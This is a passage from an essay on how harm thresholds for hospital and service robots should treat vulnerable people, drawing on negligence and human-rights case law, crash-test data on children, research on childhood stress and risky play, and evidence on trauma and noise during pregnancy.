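Whether the hospital owes anything depends on what would injure an ordinary person or someone with a known weakness, but how much it owes depends on the harm to the actual individual. This is awkward for the man with the hidden disease, because the hospital owes him nothing if the robot cracks his rib with a push of 99 N, but owes him for the whole injury if a push of 101 N does the same damage. The jump encourages hospitals to keep well below the limit, but that doesn't help a man who is injured at 99 N.

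Mental injury makes the combination even harder to maintain. York University's *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008), a commentary on the decision, predicted that trial judges would struggle to reconcile the ordinary-fortitude test with the court's statement that mental and physical injuries deserve the same treatment. Kennedy's thin-skulled man can recover from a careless defendant even if most people would have been unhurt. Mustapha also dealt with a careless defendant but recovered nothing because most people would have been unhurt.

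The court held that ordinary fortitude is a threshold test. Once a claimant shows that an ordinary person would foreseeably have suffered a mental injury, the thin-skull rule covers the full extent of the claimant's injury. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Saadati*, which removed the need for a psychiatric diagnosis, didn't change this. The distinction is workable and makes some sense, because anyone can foresee that bad driving injures people, while hardly anyone would foresee depression from a fly in a sealed bottle. But it gives psychologically vulnerable people less protection than physically vulnerable people.

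### An absolute ban with a movable threshold

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights resembles Asimov's rule more closely than the law of negligence does. It bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment absolutely, so a government can't excuse a breach by the good that came of it. But mistreatment must reach a minimum level of severity to fall under the ban, and that level explicitly depends on the circumstances. *The minimum level of severity test in light of Bouyid v Belgium*, from the European Court of Human Rights, lists the relevant ones, which include how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's sex, age and health.

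The court set out this approach in *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978). In 1971 the security forces in Northern Ireland had interrogated 14 detainees using five techniques together. They made the men stand against a wall for hours, put hoods over their heads, subjected them to continuous loud noise, and deprived them of sleep and of food and drink. The judges found that this had caused intense suffering, even if it had not caused bodily injury. They classed it as inhuman and degrading treatment but not as torture, which requires greater severity.

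The threshold can also be low. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), two brothers complained that police officers had slapped each of them once, on separate occasions, at a Brussels police station. One was 17 and the other was an adult. A smaller panel of the court had found no violation, but the Grand Chamber disagreed by 14 votes to 3, as *Bouyid v Belgium* (2016) reports. The majority held that police diminish a person's dignity when they use force that the person's conduct has not made strictly necessary.

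The three dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights called the slaps unacceptable but not severe enough for Article 3. The officers had been exasperated, each slap was isolated, and neither had serious or lasting effects. The dissenters worried that the majority was setting an unrealistic standard.

The 17-year-old's age might have lowered his threshold, but the adult, who was not unusually fragile, also won. The important factor in the adult's case was that he was under police control. A rule for robots could recognise the same factor, because a shove means something different to a patient who can't get away from the robot and depends on it for water.

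The dissenters' worry applies to any absolute rule. If a ban allows no exceptions, judges can take context into account only when they decide whether the treatment was severe enough. Designers of a robot with an absolute rule against injury would face the same problem, and could end up lowering or raising the threshold for "injury" to get the verdict they wanted.

### Whose daily life

Ethics boards that review medical research face a similar choice. American regulations relax some requirements for studies with "minimal risk", meaning that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The general definition, which dates from 1981, doesn't specify whose daily life. The separate rules on research in prisons refer to "healthy persons", which stops researchers from treating the dangers of prison as a normal part of life.

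Some ethicists read the general definition as referring to the subject's own life. They argue that a patient who has a painful procedure every week is used to it, so one more for research adds little, and that doctors can't study her disease without such procedures. Their critics reply that this lets researchers impose the most on people whose lives are already the hardest. For example, a study that nobody would allow in a safer neighbourhood would count as minimal risk for someone who lives in a violent one.

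In the 2000s, an advisory committee to the US health department sided with the critics. It recommended defining minimal risk by the daily life of the general population, but estimating a procedure's risk for its actual subjects. Taking blood poses minimal risk to most people but may not for someone whose blood doesn't clot. Under this approach, the permitted level of harm is the same for everyone, but which procedures are permitted depends on the person.

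The committee's approach also suits robots better. If each person's own life set the threshold, a robot could cause more pain to a patient with chronic pain than to a healthy visitor, just because the patient is used to it. Under the committee's approach, the general population sets the threshold, so the patient's existing pain doesn't permit the robot to hurt her more than anyone else, and any frailty that comes with it is a reason to touch her more gently. The approach doesn't require perfect safety, because the daily life of healthy people includes risks such as driving, football and stairs.

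### Dividing liberty and security

Knowlton defended the ordinary person largely on grounds of convenience. In *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues from fairness. He says that any rule about risk divides up two things everyone wants: freedom to get on with life and security from what other people do. The division is unfair if one party sets it for the other. If a driver only had to be as careful as he thought necessary, everyone else's safety would depend on his opinions. If he had to avoid upsetting or injuring even the most sensitive person on the street, that person's sensitivity would determine how much freedom he had.

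People who regard each other as equals therefore need a standard that neither side controls. Ripstein finds it in the reasonable person, who gives appropriate weight to everyone's interest in liberty and security. This is not the average person, since most people might be careless. Someone who takes more risk than the standard allows must bear the resulting losses; otherwise they remain with the victim as part of the ordinary risk of living among other people. This also helps explain the thin-skull rule, because a careless person can't choose to bear only the losses that a sturdier victim would have suffered.

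One objection is that equal limits don't give people equal security. The man with the bone disease can protect himself by staying out of the corridor, but then he gives up liberty that the porter keeps. Jacobus tenBroek, a blind legal scholar, argued similarly in *The Right to Live in the World* (1966) that disabled people have a right to take part in ordinary life, and that accident law undermined that right by treating them as careless for going out at all.

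Ripstein has a partial answer. His reasonable person is not an average person, so the standard can require others to make room for disabled people, as the judges did for Haley. Using a pavement is an important liberty, and a two-foot fence costs very little. This answer works for common disabilities and cheap precautions, but people with rare or hidden conditions still bear the losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

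Compensation can shift part of that burden without changing the threshold. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries since 1974, whether or not anyone was at fault. Although the man would still have the pain of his cracked rib, a hospital could likewise pay his bills, even though the robot had kept to its limit, and spread the cost over everyone who benefits from the deliveries.

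Ripstein's argument also applies differently when one of the parties is a machine. He balances one person's liberty against another's security, but a robot has no life of its own to lead, so the liberty at stake belongs to the hospital and to the patients waiting for medicine. Their interests are real, but they can tolerate a slow robot more easily than a person could tolerate a ban on ever jostling anyone. The limit for a robot can therefore fairly be lower than the limit for a human porter doing the same job.

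## Children

A robot in a public building should operate as if children may be present, even when none is in sight. Designers know less about what children can withstand, because the pain limits for industrial robots and most injury data come from tests on healthy adults.

Robots have already injured young children. People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) describes a serving robot that knocked down a child under four who was running in a restaurant in Chaozhou, China, cutting the skin over one eye. A court made the restaurant pay half the family's losses because the child's guardian had also been careless. In Wuhan in June 2026, a robot dog injured the forehead of a two-year-old girl who had squatted down to play with it. The same month, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported an accident with a much larger machine.

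The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that a child in South Korea suffered second-degree burns after colliding with a robot carrying hot soup. The child had looked back for a moment and then turned into the robot's path, according to iNews24's *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어* (2026), and the parent blamed the lack of a cover over the food. The bump may have been trivial, and a lid might have prevented the burn where a limit on force would not have.

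### A child's body

A typical three-year-old weighs about 15 kg and is about a metre tall, so a bumper that would hit an adult on the shin can hit a child in the chest or face. *Anatomical and Physiological Differences between Children and Adults* explains that a child's head is large and heavy for its body, and that the muscles and ligaments supporting the neck are weak. The spine starts to resemble an adult's only after the age of eight or nine. *The child and adolescent athlete* adds that the bones at the front and sides of a child's skull are thinner than an adult's.

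A child's ribs bend where an adult's would break, and the soft chest wall passes the force on to the organs behind it with little outward sign of injury, according to *Emergency Repair of an Isolated Traumatic Avulsion*. In *Characteristics of pediatric thoracic trauma*, a study of children with chest injuries, about 80% had bruised lungs and fewer than 31% had broken ribs. Many of these children had been in traffic accidents or bad falls, so the figures don't show what a gentle bump would do. *Trivial Blunt Chest Trauma Leading to Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a child who bruised their lungs in a minor fall and arrived breathless on the third day, but it calls the case atypical. Even so, a robot shouldn't conclude that a child is unhurt just because it sees no mark.

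Children also have worse balance. Van Humbeeck, Kliegl and Krampe (2023), in *Lifespan changes in postural control*, tested 299 people aged 7 to 81 and found that young adults were the steadiest, while children and older adults were about equally unsteady. In *Subjective Visual Vertical and Postural Performance in Healthy Children*, children aged six to eight were less stable than adults in every condition. Both studies measured sway, which is only indirect evidence of how easily a robot could knock children over.

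### The crash tests

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022), Paez-Granados and Billard drove a robot into dummies at a Swiss car-testing centre. The robot was a mobility device for people who can't use their legs, fitted with a hard nylon bumper. It weighed 60 kg empty, about as much as some delivery robots, and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board. The child dummy weighed 15 kg and represented a child of about three.

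The heavier version hit the child dummy's head, chest or lower legs, and the lighter one hit only the chest. The 14 collisions took place at about 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest speed is quite realistic, because a child running at 1.5 m/s can meet a robot coming the other way at 1.6 m/s.

The table gives the estimated risk of a serious injury (AIS3+) from the impact itself. All the head impacts used the 133 kg version.

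| Speed of impact | Head Injury Criterion | Peak head acceleration | Head risk | Chest risk, 60 kg | Chest risk, 133 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | 30 g | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | 62 g | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 194 g | 14% | 32% | 51% |

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) is a measure from car safety that combines how sharply a blow accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts:

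$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}.$$

Here $a$ is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and time is in seconds. A computer tries every interval of up to 15 milliseconds and keeps the one that gives the highest value. A steady 60 g for 10 milliseconds gives $0.01 \times 60^{2.5} \approx 279$. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the result by $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7, whereas doubling the duration would only double it.

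To turn a HIC value into a risk, researchers use curves fitted to adult injuries. Alhaddad, Cabibihan and Bonarini, in *Head Impact Severity Measures from Small Social Robots Thrown during Meltdown*, used such a curve to study what happens when an autistic child throws a small robot at somebody's head. (The risk was generally low, though concussion was possible in extreme cases.) For serious injuries, the curve is

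$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(\text{HIC}) - 7.452}{0.740}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Paez-Granados and Billard's scaling factor for a child this size is 0.712, so a HIC of 549 counts as $549/0.712 \approx 771$ in an adult. The formula then gives their 14%. But their supplement also prints a different curve, which gives about 31% for the same blow. The true risk to a child is therefore quite uncertain, even though the acceleration was measured precisely.

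The chest figures are no more reliable. They are based on how far the dummy's chest was compressed, which predicts broken ribs better than it predicts damage to the organs behind them. Each figure also comes from a single collision. When the 133 kg robot hit the chest slightly faster, at 3.2 m/s, the estimated risk fell from 51% to 40%, so the gap between the two robots may partly be chance.

At the two lower speeds, the fall was far more dangerous than the impact itself. Every collision knocked the child dummy over, and its head usually hit the concrete floor. In the four tests at 1.0 m/s, the estimated risk of a serious head injury from the fall was between 38% and 62%. At 1.5 m/s it ranged from 7% to 68%, so slowing down didn't reliably make the fall safer.

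These figures probably overstate the danger, because a dummy can't take a step or put out its hands. Karen Adolph and colleagues found in 2012 that toddlers learning to walk fall about 17 times an hour, and very few of those falls injure them seriously. The tests measure how bad an unbroken fall can be, but not how often a robot would cause one.

### Concussion at 0.15 metres per second

Paez-Granados and Billard also built a computer model of a robot hitting a child's head. It predicts concussion when the robot moves at only 0.15 m/s, which seems to contradict the tests at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s.

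The 0.15 m/s figure is the robot's own speed. The model assumes that the child is moving towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, so they collide at 1.65 m/s. In the test at 1.5 m/s, the dummy's head reached 61.6 g, just below the model's concussion threshold of 62 g, so the model and the test agree closely. The table shows almost no risk at 1.5 m/s because it counts only serious injuries, and a concussion is usually milder.

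The same correction applies to the model's prediction of a 5% risk of skull fracture at 1.41 m/s. The article calls this a relative speed, but the supplement treats it as the robot's speed and gives an impact speed of about 3.0 m/s. The supplement fits the tests better, since the head's acceleration reached 194 g at 3.1 m/s, slightly above the 180 g threshold for that risk.

This agreement arises partly because the researchers fitted the model to the same three head impacts. The concussion threshold is also very rough. The supplement gives it as 62.4 g, plus or minus 29 g, so some children could be concussed at much lower speeds and others might avoid concussion at higher ones.

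If the model is right, a speed limit can't fully protect a child, because a child who runs into a parked robot at 1.65 m/s gets the same blow as one who walks into a moving robot. A softer surface helps in both cases, and in the model a rubber cover reduced peak acceleration by up to 82%. Making the robot lighter helps much less, unless it weighs under about 20 kg.

Other tests have been narrower. In *Estimating child collision injury based on automotive accident data*, Fujikawa, Kubota and colleagues (2013) used a dummy of a six-year-old and told manufacturers to consider head injuries. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) tested whether a park-cleaning robot could detect a five-year-old standing up and squatting down. The robot's camera recognised most of the test objects but missed the leg of a charcoal grill, and wasn't certified for safety use. Testing for squatting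 is sensible, given what happened to the girl in Wuhan.

### Less force, more acceleration

The contact formula in the industrial standard shows why designers can't simply apply an adult force limit to a child. As Zanella and colleagues derive it, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{k\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

Suppose a 60 kg robot hits an adult's head of 4.5 kg and a child's head of 2.7 kg at the same speed, and both heads are equally stiff. Then $\mu$ is 4.19 kg for the adult and 2.58 kg for the child, and

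$$\frac{F_\text{child}}{F_\text{adult}} = \sqrt{\frac{2.58}{4.19}} \approx 0.79.$$

The child's head meets about 21% less force, because it is lighter and moves away more easily. But acceleration is force divided by mass, so

$$\frac{a_\text{child}}{a_\text{adult}} \approx 0.79 \times \frac{4.5}{2.7} \approx 1.31.$$

The child's head accelerates about 31% more than the adult's, and HIC measures acceleration. A designer who looked only at force would conclude that the child was safer. If the same force limit applied to both, the robot could approach the child 27% faster, and the child's head would then accelerate 67% more than the adult's.

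Real heads differ in stiffness. A child's thinner skull is probably less stiff, which would reduce both the force and the acceleration but bend the bone further. The formula also ignores the neck. It is accurate enough to show that a child needs a separate limit on acceleration, but not to calculate that limit.

### Frights that pass and stress that lasts

Psychological harm to children is harder to test for than head injury. A toddler may scream at the beeper of a robot in a corridor and be laughing a minute later, while another child may be afraid of that corridor for weeks.

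The National Scientific Council on the Developing Child, a group of American researchers, divides stress in childhood into three kinds. Positive stress is brief and mild, as from an injection or a first day with a new carer, and is a normal part of growing up. Tolerable stress is more severe, as after a death in the family, but adults help the child to recover. Toxic stress is strong, frequent or prolonged, as in abuse or chronic neglect, and the child doesn't have enough support from adults. The theory is that stress hormones then stay high for so long that they disrupt the developing brain.

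On this view, whether a fright does damage depends partly on what happens afterwards. The baby the delivery robot woke in the hospital will probably be fine if somebody picks him up. If the robot wakes him every night and nobody comes, the same noise is much more worrying. A robot that has frightened a child should therefore fetch an adult, and its designers should limit how often it frightens the same child.

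The best evidence that a lack of care does lasting damage comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in Romania, which studied 136 young children living in institutions and moved half of them, chosen at random, to foster families. The fostered children later had higher IQs on average than those who stayed, and those who moved before about the age of two also had more normal stress responses. Because the selection was random, the difference in care must have caused much of this. But growing up in an institution is an extreme form of neglect, so the project can't show how much neglect is enough to cause damage.

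Critics object mainly to extending the idea to milder troubles. Much of the evidence comes from adults recalling their childhoods, as in the surveys of verbal abuse. Jessie Baldwin and colleagues found in 2019 that more than half of the people with a record of childhood maltreatment didn't report it later, and more than half of those who reported it had no such record. In 2021 they found that the number of adverse experiences a child had predicted that child's later health poorly, even though groups with higher counts were less healthy on average. No accepted medical test shows when tolerable stress has become toxic.

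The theory still helps rule out some cases as injuries. Nothing in it suggests that one fright or one sharp "Stop!" at the top of the stairs injures a healthy child who has someone to turn to. It does not rule out injury when a robot tells a child every day that he is stupid, and a robot has no good reason to say this even once.

### Sparing a child all distress

If the First Law's ban on harm through inaction covered every fear and scrape, a robot looking after children would have to keep them off climbing frames, and probably away from other children.

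The Norwegian psychologists Ellen Sandseter and Leif Kennair argue that keeping children from risky play would be bad for them. In their view, children seek out heights, speed and rough play because these help them outgrow fears that protected them when they were younger. A 2015 review of 21 papers on risky outdoor play, by Mariana Brussoni and colleagues, found mostly positive effects, especially on physical activity.

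A New Zealand study followed about a thousand people from birth. Richie Poulton and colleagues reported in 1998 that participants who had been injured in a fall between the ages of five and nine were less likely to fear heights at 18. The falls may not have caused this difference, however. Bold children climb more, so they fall more, and they may grow into bold adults.

Evidence about anxious children is stronger because it includes a randomised trial. Eli Lebowitz and colleagues (2020) studied 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. Half had cognitive behavioural therapy. The other half had no treatment themselves, but their parents learned to stop helping them avoid what they feared and to show confidence that the children could cope. The two groups improved about equally. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the children might have improved anyway, but it still suggests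 that protecting an anxious child from every fear can keep the anxiety going.

For children in general, the effect of overprotection may be small. Bryce McLeod, Jeffrey Wood and John Weisz combined 47 studies in 2007 and found that parenting explained only about 4% of the variation in children's anxiety. A robot that was slightly too cautious would probably do little damage, but one that prevented all distress would deprive children of ordinary play and independence, even if it didn't make them anxious.

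People accept real risks for the sake of play. European and American standards for playground surfaces allow a HIC of up to 1,000 in a test fall, nearly twice the value from the robot's blow to the head at 3.1 m/s. The playground limit doesn't justify the robot's blow, because a child who falls from a climbing frame was having fun and learning to climb, while a child whom a delivery robot knocks over gains nothing. The robot should let children take reasonable risks of their own, but it shouldn't frighten or bump them for their own good.

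### Needles, grips and smacks

An adult can agree to a painful treatment, and that agreement changes whether the pain wrongs him. A two-year-old can't agree to a vaccination, so a parent usually decides for her. The injection is for her own good, but because she can't consent to it, the adults have a duty to make it as painless as they can.

Older children can sometimes decide for themselves. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 in England can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. If a child who can understand what is happening says no to an injection, a robot helping with it should at least stop and call a nurse.

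A sharp tug on the hand or wrist can partly dislocate a small child's elbow. This injury, called a pulled elbow, occurs mainly in children under five. Doctors can usually put the elbow right in moments, so the risk is clearly worth taking if a robot catches a toddler by the wrist at the top of a staircase, but not if she is wandering into the wrong room. If the robot has time, blocking her way with a padded surface would be better in both cases.

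A smack differs from both because it is meant to hurt. Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor (2016) combined studies of about 161,000 children and found that spanking was linked to worse results on 13 of 17 measures, such as aggression and mental health. Critics such as Robert Larzelere and Christopher Ferguson reply that badly behaved children get smacked more often. When researchers allow for the children's earlier behaviour, the link becomes very small. Anja Heilmann and colleagues (2021) reviewed 69 studies that followed children over time and found that physical punishment predicted more behaviour problems later and no improvements. The size of the damage is therefore in dispute, but there is little evidence of a benefit.

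Some laws have allowed parents to hit a child in ways that would be a crime against an adult. The Children Act 2004 kept the defence of "reasonable punishment" for common assault in England and Wales but removed it for actual bodily harm. Guidance to prosecutors set the limit at temporary reddening of the skin. Wales and Scotland have since abolished the defence. In 2004, Canada's Supreme Court allowed parents to use only minor force with passing effects, and ruled out hitting children under two, hitting teenagers, using an object and striking the head.

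These thresholds are also relative, but unlike the ones that protect children, they make the smaller person put up with more. Their defenders justify them by parents' authority to discipline their children, not because they think children are tougher. A robot has no such authority, so it can't use the parents' threshold.

Sweden took a simpler approach in 1979, when it became the first country to ban physical punishment of children, and more than 60 others have followed. Swedish law also forbids humiliating treatment. Under a ban like this, nobody has to measure how red the skin is or how long the child cried. Designers can likewise forbid a robot to punish a child by hurting or humiliating her, however slightly. They would still need numerical limits for accidental collisions.

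## Pregnant women

For most people, the onset of pain is a cautious limit because a blow usually hurts well before it injures. Pain is a less reliable warning during pregnancy. A delivery robot could jolt a woman who is seven months pregnant without causing her pain, and she could still lose the pregnancy that night.

This is very unlikely after any single bump, but most of the losses that follow an injury follow a minor one. Murphy and Quinlan (2014), in *Trauma in Pregnancy*, a review for family doctors, report that nine in ten injuries during pregnancy are minor, yet 60% to 70% of the fetal deaths associated with injury come after minor injuries. Minor injuries are not the more dangerous kind. If 90% of injuries precede 65% of the deaths and the other 10% precede 35%, a major injury is about

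$$\frac{35/10}{65/90} \approx 5$$

times as likely to end in a death. Minor injuries account for most deaths because there are so many of them, and a slow robot would cause hardly any other kind.

### How the placenta tears

The placenta, which supplies the fetus with oxygen from the mother's blood, grows on the inner wall of the womb. Because the womb is elastic and the placenta isn't, a sudden stop or shove that changes the womb's shape can shear the placenta away from the wall. Doctors call this placental abruption. Blood collects in the gap and may force more of the placenta off the wall. The detached part no longer supplies oxygen.

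Pressure may also contribute. The Hospitalist's *Minor Maternal Trauma Can Be Deadly for Fetus* describes tests with pregnant crash dummies in which the pressure peaked at 550 and 600 millimetres of mercury, several times that of a strong labour contraction. Suction followed at the back of the womb, where it could pull the placenta loose.

The fetus's chance of survival depends on how much of the placenta separates. *Prediction of Placental Abruption of Pregnant Women Drivers with Various Collision Velocities* gives a fetal death rate below 30% if less than 30% of the placenta separates, and 80% to 100% if more than half does.

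The danger also changes during the pregnancy. In the first three months, the womb has thick walls and sits inside the pelvis, which shields it. By the last three months, its walls are thin and it sticks out in front, at about the height of many robots' trays.

An abruption may not appear until 24 hours after the injury, and ultrasound detects only about a quarter of cases. Counting contractions works better. Murphy and Quinlan report that every woman who had an abruption had at least eight contractions an hour during the first four hours of monitoring. They recommend monitoring anyone more than 20 weeks pregnant for at least four hours after an injury. A hospital robot that bumps a visibly pregnant woman's abdomen should therefore call a nurse, even if she says she is fine.

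### How often minor injuries do damage

Studies disagree about the risk, partly because they define "minor" differently. *Obstetric and neonatal outcome following minor trauma in pregnancy* (Weiner, Gluck and colleagues, 2016) included only women with very slight injuries, no immediate complaints and normal results on their first checks. A three-year study summarised in NEJM Clinician excluded only life-threatening injuries. *The impact of minor trauma during pregnancy on maternal and neonatal outcomes* (Tenami, Tankel and colleagues, 2023) used a cut-off on a standard injury score, and two-thirds of its patients had a bruised abdomen.

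Two studies of national records from Taiwan were far larger but covered injuries of all severities. *Association of Traumatic Injury With Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in Taiwan* (Pai, Wiratama and colleagues, 2021) looked at women who had emergency treatment for an injury. *Pregnancy trauma and risks of hypoxia, convulsions, cerebral palsy and respiratory complications* (Hsieh, Lin and Lin, 2026) followed the children of injured mothers for at least three years.

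| Study | Injured women | Outcome | Injured | Uninjured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiner and colleagues | 946 | Abruption or fetal death | 0 | Not studied |
| NEJM Clinician | 256 with known births | Abruption | 0.4% (one woman) | Not studied |
| Tenami and colleagues | 388 | Birth before 37 weeks | 17.3% | 5.7% |
| Pai and colleagues | 62,452 | Early birth, low birth weight, birth defect or stillbirth | 14.6% | 13.2% |
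| Hsieh and colleagues | 55,500 | Lack of oxygen before or during birth | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The result of zero gives only limited reassurance, because with 946 women the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and these women had already passed the checks that might have revealed a problem. In the study of 256 births, 49 women had an abruption, an early birth or an unusually small baby. "Unusually small" meant the lightest tenth for the stage of pregnancy, so about a tenth of any group would be counted for that reason alone.

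The threefold gap in early births is the most worrying figure. After statistical adjustment, the only difference Tenami and colleagues still found was that injured women gave birth earlier. But they put all the outcomes into one model, including both early birth and the week of birth, which measure nearly the same thing. The adjustment therefore can't show that the other differences weren't real. A third of the injured women gave birth elsewhere or were lost to follow-up, and the researchers couldn't report fetal deaths.

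A third Taiwanese study, of 20,844 births after road crashes, reported minor injuries separately. According to BMJ Group's *Pregnant women in traffic collisions at heightened risk of birth complications*, women with minor injuries were 70% more likely to have an abruption than women who had not been in a crash. *Trauma and pregnancy* (2023), a clinical review, puts the normal rate at 2 to 10 per 1,000 births, so a 70% increase would mean about one to seven extra cases per 1,000. Some of the increase may have other causes, since the women in crashes were also poorer and took more risks with alcohol and drugs.

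A risk of a few in a thousand is small for one woman but substantial across the thousands a fleet of robots might bump. A nudge in a corridor is probably much safer than a minor crash, but designers can't derive a force limit from these studies because they recorded injuries without recording the forces involved.

### Crash models and missing robot limits

Car-safety researchers come closer to a numerical threshold for injury. In *Factors Affecting the Severity of Placental Abruption in Pregnant Vehicle Drivers*, Tanaka, Motozawa and colleagues (2021) built a computer model of a small woman, 30 weeks pregnant, driving without a seat belt. Doubling the collision speed from 3 to 6 m/s increased the area torn from the uterus about tenfold, to roughly a fifth of the placenta. *Severity of Placental Abruption in Restrained Pregnant Vehicle Drivers* describes a similar model, which its developers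 compared with a sled test of a pregnant dummy. This model treats the join between placenta and uterus as torn once the stress there exceeds 15.6 kilopascals, about 1.6 newtons per square centimetre. Because that stress is deep inside the body, the figure can't serve as a limit on pressure at the skin.

The collision formula from the industrial standard allows a rough comparison between a car crash and a robot collision. If a fixed steering wheel stops a 60 kg woman moving at 3 m/s, her body and the wheel must absorb $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 60 \times 3^2 = 270$ J. If a 60 kg robot hits her at the same speed while she is standing free, the effective mass of the pair is 30 kg and the energy is 135 J. If her back is against a wall, the energy is 270 J, the same as in the crash. At 1 m/s, the robot collision involves 15 J if she is standing free and 30 J if she is against the wall.

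A slow robot is unlikely to tear a pregnant woman's placenta by impact alone, unless a narrow edge concentrates the blow on her abdomen. A fall may be worse. Nearly half the women in Tenami and colleagues' study had fallen, and a robot that hits a pregnant woman's shins could easily knock her over.

The risk to a pregnancy depends partly on where force is applied to the woman's body. Murphy and Quinlan cite crash data in which half the pregnancies had a bad outcome when the woman wore her seat belt wrongly, compared with 29% when she wore it properly, with the lap belt below the bump. Robot designers could likewise keep hard parts away from abdomen height.

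The contact limits for robots are not based on such evidence. In *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians*, Paez-Granados, Gonon and colleagues used the industrial pain thresholds to assess a mobility robot but conceded that these give "no real guarantees on safety" for groups such as pregnant women. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the Fraunhofer team's doctors turned away volunteers with existing conditions that could cause complications. Work on a new international standard for contact thresholds began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*. Its drafters can hardly fill this gap by testing volunteers, because it would be unethical to hit pregnant women with increasing force to find the limit, and the women's pain wouldn't reveal it anyway.

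### Noise in the womb

A fetus responds to sound from about the twentieth week. The mother's body muffles high and middle pitches by more than 20 dB but lets low ones through almost unchanged. Her ear protectors don't protect the fetus, because the sound reaches it through her abdomen.

The largest study of the consequences is *Maternal Occupational Exposure to Noise during Pregnancy and Hearing Dysfunction in Children* (Selander, Albin and colleagues, 2015). It linked Swedish records of 1,422,333 births between 1986 and 2008 to the noise typical of each mother's job, and counted children whom specialists later diagnosed with hearing loss, tinnitus or related problems. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the rates of diagnosis at a given age, with 95% intervals in brackets.

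| Mother's average noise at work | All employed mothers | Full-time, under 20 days' leave |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75 dB(A) | 1 | 1 |
| 75–84 dB(A) | 1.05 (1.00–1.10) | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| 85 dB(A) or more | 1.27 (0.99–1.64) | 1.82 (1.08–3.08) |

Among mothers with noisy jobs who were mostly away from work, the ratio was 0.74, with a wide interval of 0.35 to 1.56. This pattern suggests that the noise caused the damage, rather than something else about women who take such jobs. But the figure of 1.82 rests on only 14 children with noise-exposed mothers. Musicians were one of the largest groups in the noisiest category, and their children may grow up around loud instruments. Three earlier studies were very small, and one found no link.

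Before adjustment, about 9 in 1,000 children in the quietest group had a diagnosis, compared with 11 in 1,000 in the noisiest. If the link is causal, noise within the usual limit for protecting a pregnant worker's hearing can still injure her child. Selander and colleagues conclude that pregnant women shouldn't work in high noise, but say they can't yet name a safe level.

They also had only A-weighted measurements, which give less weight to the deep sounds that reach the fetus most easily. A robot with a low-pitched motor could therefore get a low reading on a standard noise meter and still be unsuitable to have near a pregnant woman all day.

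### Disasters, grief and ordinary upset

The judges in *Dulieu* accepted that fright had made a pregnant barmaid give birth early, but one case can't show how often this happens. Better evidence comes from studies of severe events that women did not choose. Florencia Torche (2011) studied births after a 2005 earthquake in northern Chile and found that babies whose mothers were in the first three months of pregnancy when it struck were about 50 grams lighter on average. Quetzal Class and colleagues (2011) examined 2.6 million Swedish pregnancies and found that women who lost a close relative in the fifth or sixth month had a somewhat higher risk of an early birth or a small baby.

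Bereavement also changes the home a child grows up in. To separate the two effects, Petra Persson and Maya Rossin-Slater (2018) compared Swedish children whose relative died during the pregnancy with children whose relative died soon after the birth. The first group were more likely to take medication for attention disorders in childhood and for anxiety or depression as adults.

The findings on everyday upset are quite different. Janet DiPietro and colleagues (2006) followed about a hundred healthy women and found that the children of those who reported more distress in pregnancy were slightly ahead in development at age two. The sample was small and fairly privileged, so the study doesn't show that distress is good for a fetus, but it gives no reason to treat a robot's rude remark or sudden beep as a danger to one. A robot that wrongly told a pregnant woman her husband had died would be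 much closer to the events in the Swedish studies.

### One person or two

Asimov's rule protects "a human being", and people disagree about whether a pregnant woman counts as one or two.

On one view, an injury to the pregnancy is an injury to the woman. A placental abruption fits this view easily, because she bleeds from the wall of her womb and can die. She can also suffer a lasting psychological injury from the loss. The rule then doesn't have to protect anyone besides the woman, and needs only a lower limit for contact with her body. But the view has trouble with a child found at five to be partly deaf from noise at the mother's work, because the noise may never have affected her body.

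On the other view, the robot also has to protect either the fetus, if it already counts as a human being, or only the child it will become. A rule that protects only the future child doesn't depend on the moral status of a fetus. Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child didn't exist when the glass was left, but that is no excuse. However, a rule that protects only future children doesn't cover a blow that ends the pregnancy, since no child is born to suffer from it.

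English law combines these ideas. In 1997 the House of Lords considered the case of a man who had stabbed his pregnant girlfriend. Their daughter was born very early and died after four months. The Court of Appeal had treated the fetus as part of the mother, but the Lords regarded the two as distinct organisms, though they said a fetus is not a person in law. Under an Act of 1976, a child born disabled can sue someone who caused the disability before birth, but usually not the mother, unless she caused it by her driving.

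Whether the fetus counts as a separate subject hardly changes the threshold for bumps, because a blow that tears the placenta injures the woman either way. It matters a great deal for noise, because only the separate-subject view clearly requires a limit below the one that protects the woman's hearing.

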